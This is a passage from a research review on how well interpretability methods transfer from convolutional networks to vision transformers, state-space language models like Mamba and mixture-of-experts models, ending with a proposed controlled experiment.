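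ViTs tend to be closer to people in shape bias than convolutional networks are, even though convolutional networks are more brain-like in design. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent ViTs it tested could use shape to separate objects from their backgrounds, whether they had learned from labels, captions or images alone. But *Teaching deep networks to see shape* describes transformers that could not learn to classify simple artificial images by shape, although other networks could. The paper does not settle whether they failed because of their architecture or because the images were too artificial. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, untrained transformers grouped objects by colour and trained ones grouped them by shape, except for the smallest model.

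Training data can greatly change a model's shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used training images modelled on how human vision develops. The resulting model had a shape bias of 0.90, about the score of a four-year-old, compared with 0.34 for a control model. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the control.

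A stronger shape bias doesn't guarantee human-like recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) used images altered to remove most of their texture but keep part of the outline. On these images, a ViT retained less of its normal accuracy than a second convolutional network did, by 0.08 to 0.11. It should have retained more if shape bias were the main difference between the architectures. But the ViT was very small, and the altered images came from a convolutional network, which may have given the second convolutional network an advantage.

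Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether networks that make more human-like decisions are easier to interpret. They had thought this plausible because such networks might rely on features people recognise. They ranked their nine networks by similarity to human decisions and compared the ranking with how well people predicted the responses of each network's units. People did no better on the more human-like networks, with either photographs or synthetic images. Nine networks are too few to rule out a weak relation, but the result does not support the idea that the tools fail because newer networks behave less like people.

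### Rival causes

Newer networks differ from GoogLeNet in much more than their use of attention. They are often larger, learn from more data or under different objectives, and use other activation functions. Researchers have also spent less time adapting interpretability methods to them. Some comparisons partly separate these possible causes of failure.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
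| Loss of convolution | ConvNeXt and ViT against GoogLeNet | People understood units in both newer networks less well, though ConvNeXt is convolutional |
| Adversarial robustness | ResNet-50 with and without robust training | Synthetic images became more useful, but photographs remained better |
| Training objective | A small ViT trained with and without labels | It came to resemble the brain in fewer steps without labels |
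| Type of attention | Hybrid MobileViT against linear-attention EfficientViT | Grad-CAM located objects well on the hybrid but not on EfficientViT |
| Tuning of the tools | GoogLeNet's settings on other convolutional networks | The settings did not transfer well |

The hybrid EfficientViT also contains convolutions, so adding some convolution is not enough to make Grad-CAM work. The type of attention may matter more. But the networks also differ in size, and Nishankar and colleagues leave a comparison of equally large ones to future work.

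The training objective may matter more for ViTs than for convolutional networks. Gokce and Schrimpf found that a ResNet-50 came to resemble the brain at a similar pace whichever objective they used, but a small ViT took many more steps with labels than with self-supervised training. A comparison that uses only one objective may therefore put one architecture at a disadvantage.

Less is known about the effect of activation functions, because no comparison in the table changes only the activation function. GoogLeNet and ResNets replace negative values with zero, while ConvNeXt and most ViTs use a smooth function called GELU, which turns −1 into about −0.16. Units with GELU can therefore give small negative responses to images without the feature they detect, and rules that rely on a sharp cut at zero, such as guided backpropagation's, have no exact equivalent for GELU. An explanation based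 on GELU fits the scores for ConvNeXt and ViTs as well as one based on attention.

Convolution has some effects of its own, but a real difference between architectures can fail to explain a difference in how well a tool works, or even suggest the opposite of what happens. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* found that adversarial changes for purely convolutional networks contain more fine detail than those for ViTs and hybrids. That result might lead one to expect noisier synthesised images on convolutional networks, but Fel and colleagues found excess fine detail in images from a ViT and not in those from VGG.

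### Recurrent and state-space language models

Language models offer a separate test, because some recent designs drop standard attention without becoming more like convolutional image networks. Transformers compare each token with earlier ones. Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV instead keep a running summary of the text, the hidden state. In simplified form, Mamba, a state-space model, updates each number in its state by

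hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ xₜ,

where xₜ is the new input, and aₜ and bₜ, which depend on that input, determine how much to keep and how much to add. Take three tokens with inputs 4, 1 and 3:

```
token   input   keep (a)   add (b)   state
1       4       1          1         4
2       1       1          0         4
3       3       0.5        1         5
```

The final 5 is the sum of 2 from the first token and 3 from the third, but a researcher can't tell this from the number alone. They can recover each token's share by multiplying the values of a and b along the way, whereas an attention table lists such weights directly.

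*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced three transformer findings in the recurrent networks Mamba and RWKV. Contrastive activation addition steers a model by adding the average difference between its activations for two kinds of example, such as factual and invented answers. The tuned lens uses a linear map trained for each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activations, and its predictions improve in later layers. When a model has been fine-tuned to give wrong answers, a simple classifier trained on its activations can often still recover the right one.

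All three methods need only a vector of activations for each token and layer, which recurrent models also have. Circuit methods depend more on how information moves between tokens. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studied Mamba on a task for which researchers had already traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, a transformer. *WriteSAE* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders for the recurrent state itself.

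Similar activations don't guarantee similar circuits. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that circuits in Mamba and a transformer had a similarity of 0.78 in their activations but only 0.23 in their function. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m, a transformer, on 10 million tokens. Pythia had separate features for unusual kinds of formatting, while Mamba combined unrelated oddities in what the paper calls "junk drawer" neurons. The paper attributes this to Mamba's fixed-size state, which has to compress all earlier input. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size.

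*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that transfer is difficult in the other direction too, because circuit methods written for transformers don't apply directly to convolutional networks. It also gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which send each activation to a few of many subnetworks. Replacing an activation can change which subnetworks the later layers use, so if the output changes, the researcher doesn't know how much of the change came from the replaced activation and how much from the new route. Such a model can be a transformer in every other respect, so distance from biology doesn't explain this failure.

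Researchers studying language models have moved away from analyzing single units. In a 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues treat neurons and attention heads as poor units for dividing up a network, since both can be polysemantic. They describe work with sparse autoencoders and related methods, as well as probes and circuits. They also ask researchers to test whether their descriptions of a network's parts are right, which applies equally to convolutional networks.

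### Cannell and Pope on architectures that people did not design

People designed all the architectures discussed so far. In *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, Jacob Cannell predicted that systems that design themselves would defeat interpretability. He based this on the history of computer vision, which had moved from hand-designed feature detectors to convolutional networks and then to simpler, more general designs such as transformers and MLP-Mixer, leaving more of the design to training at each step.

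Quintin Pope replied that such systems might be easier to interpret, because he expected their parts to specialise as brain regions do. He also argued that architectures vary less than Cannell supposed, since a neuroscientist who studies human brains can easily adapt to studying squirrel brains. He thought a self-optimising system would probably settle on a few designs that work well.

Pope's main argument was that a network's parts need representations in a consistent form because they have to use each other's results. The network also has to turn some of these representations into output that people can read. Researchers should therefore be able to apply the output step to earlier layers, as they had already done with some success in transformers. Pope also proposed training a large model so that smaller models with different architectures could easily learn its internal representations,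 since representations that suit many kinds of learner might suit people too.

Cannell doubted that any of this would happen without extra work. He argued that the brain already trains some of its parts on the output of others, yet the regions most involved are among the hardest to understand. He also compared computers from the 1950s with modern ones, which are far harder to understand in depth even though both have readable inputs and outputs. His main concern was that even good tools will fall behind if systems change faster than people can study them and spending on interpretability doesn't grow to match. He thought researchers would eventually have to hand the work to AI systems they already trusted.

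The tuned lens works on Mamba and RWKV, which modestly supports Pope, because a method based on shared representations still worked when the architecture changed. This doesn't settle the dispute, since people designed both models and researchers had time to study them. Cannell's case for pessimism depends mainly on speed and complexity, which could make the tools fail even on a very brain-like system if it kept redesigning itself.

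### An experiment to separate the causes

No existing comparison varies the built-in assumptions one at a time while holding the rival causes fixed. Gokce and Schrimpf's 600 networks come close in scale but measure similarity to the brain, not interpretability. Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, trained convolutional networks, ViTs and a third design from scratch to compare the features they learned. A direct test could combine these approaches in five networks:

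| Network | Change | Assumption removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Standard convolutional network | None |
| B | A with the same grid size in every layer | Spatial hierarchy |
| C | B with filters that span the whole image | Locality |
| D | C with separate weights at each position | Shared weights |
| E | C with mixing weights calculated for each image | Fixed connections |

All five should have the same number of weights and the same training images, objective and activation function. Matching size is hardest for D. On a 14 by 14 grid, a shared filter that spans the image needs 27 × 27 = 729 weights, one for each possible offset between two positions, while D's separate weights for every pair of positions number 196 × 196 = 38,416. To match the others in size, D would need far fewer channels, which could itself increase superposition, so the experiment should also include a version of C with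 equally few channels.

Networks with fewer built-in assumptions learn more slowly from limited data, so researchers need to match accuracy separately. They could save each network throughout training and compare versions that reach the same accuracy, such as 70 per cent on ImageNet, as well as the fully trained versions. They should also restore individual assumptions to E, since removing locality may have a different effect in a network that uses attention.

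For each tool, researchers should make the same number of attempts to find good settings for every network, using units that are not in the final test. They could then try E's settings on A, the convolutional network. If E's settings fail on A as badly as A's settings fail on E, much of the apparent advantage of convolution comes from years of tuning.

Separating the effect of a network's design from that of its resemblance to the brain requires a second version of each network, trained to match human importance maps as in Linsley and colleagues' study. This training should bring the network's internal responses closer to the brain's without changing its design. If the tools then work better on all five designs, resemblance probably helps, although the human maps might also make features more readable for another reason. If the tools work no better but still get worse from A to E, the designs'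 built-in assumptions are the more likely cause. Heatmaps should be judged by the effect of removing object parts, not by agreement with human maps, because the training directly improves that agreement.

Repeating everything with a second activation function and three random starts gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 networks, not counting the extra versions of C and E. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 units per network with 30 people per unit. Doing the same here would require 151,200 responses for each kind of explanation, which would cost about $19,000 at the rate they estimated for GoogLeNet. They designed their study to detect differences of ten percentage points, and detecting differences of five would take roughly four times as much data.
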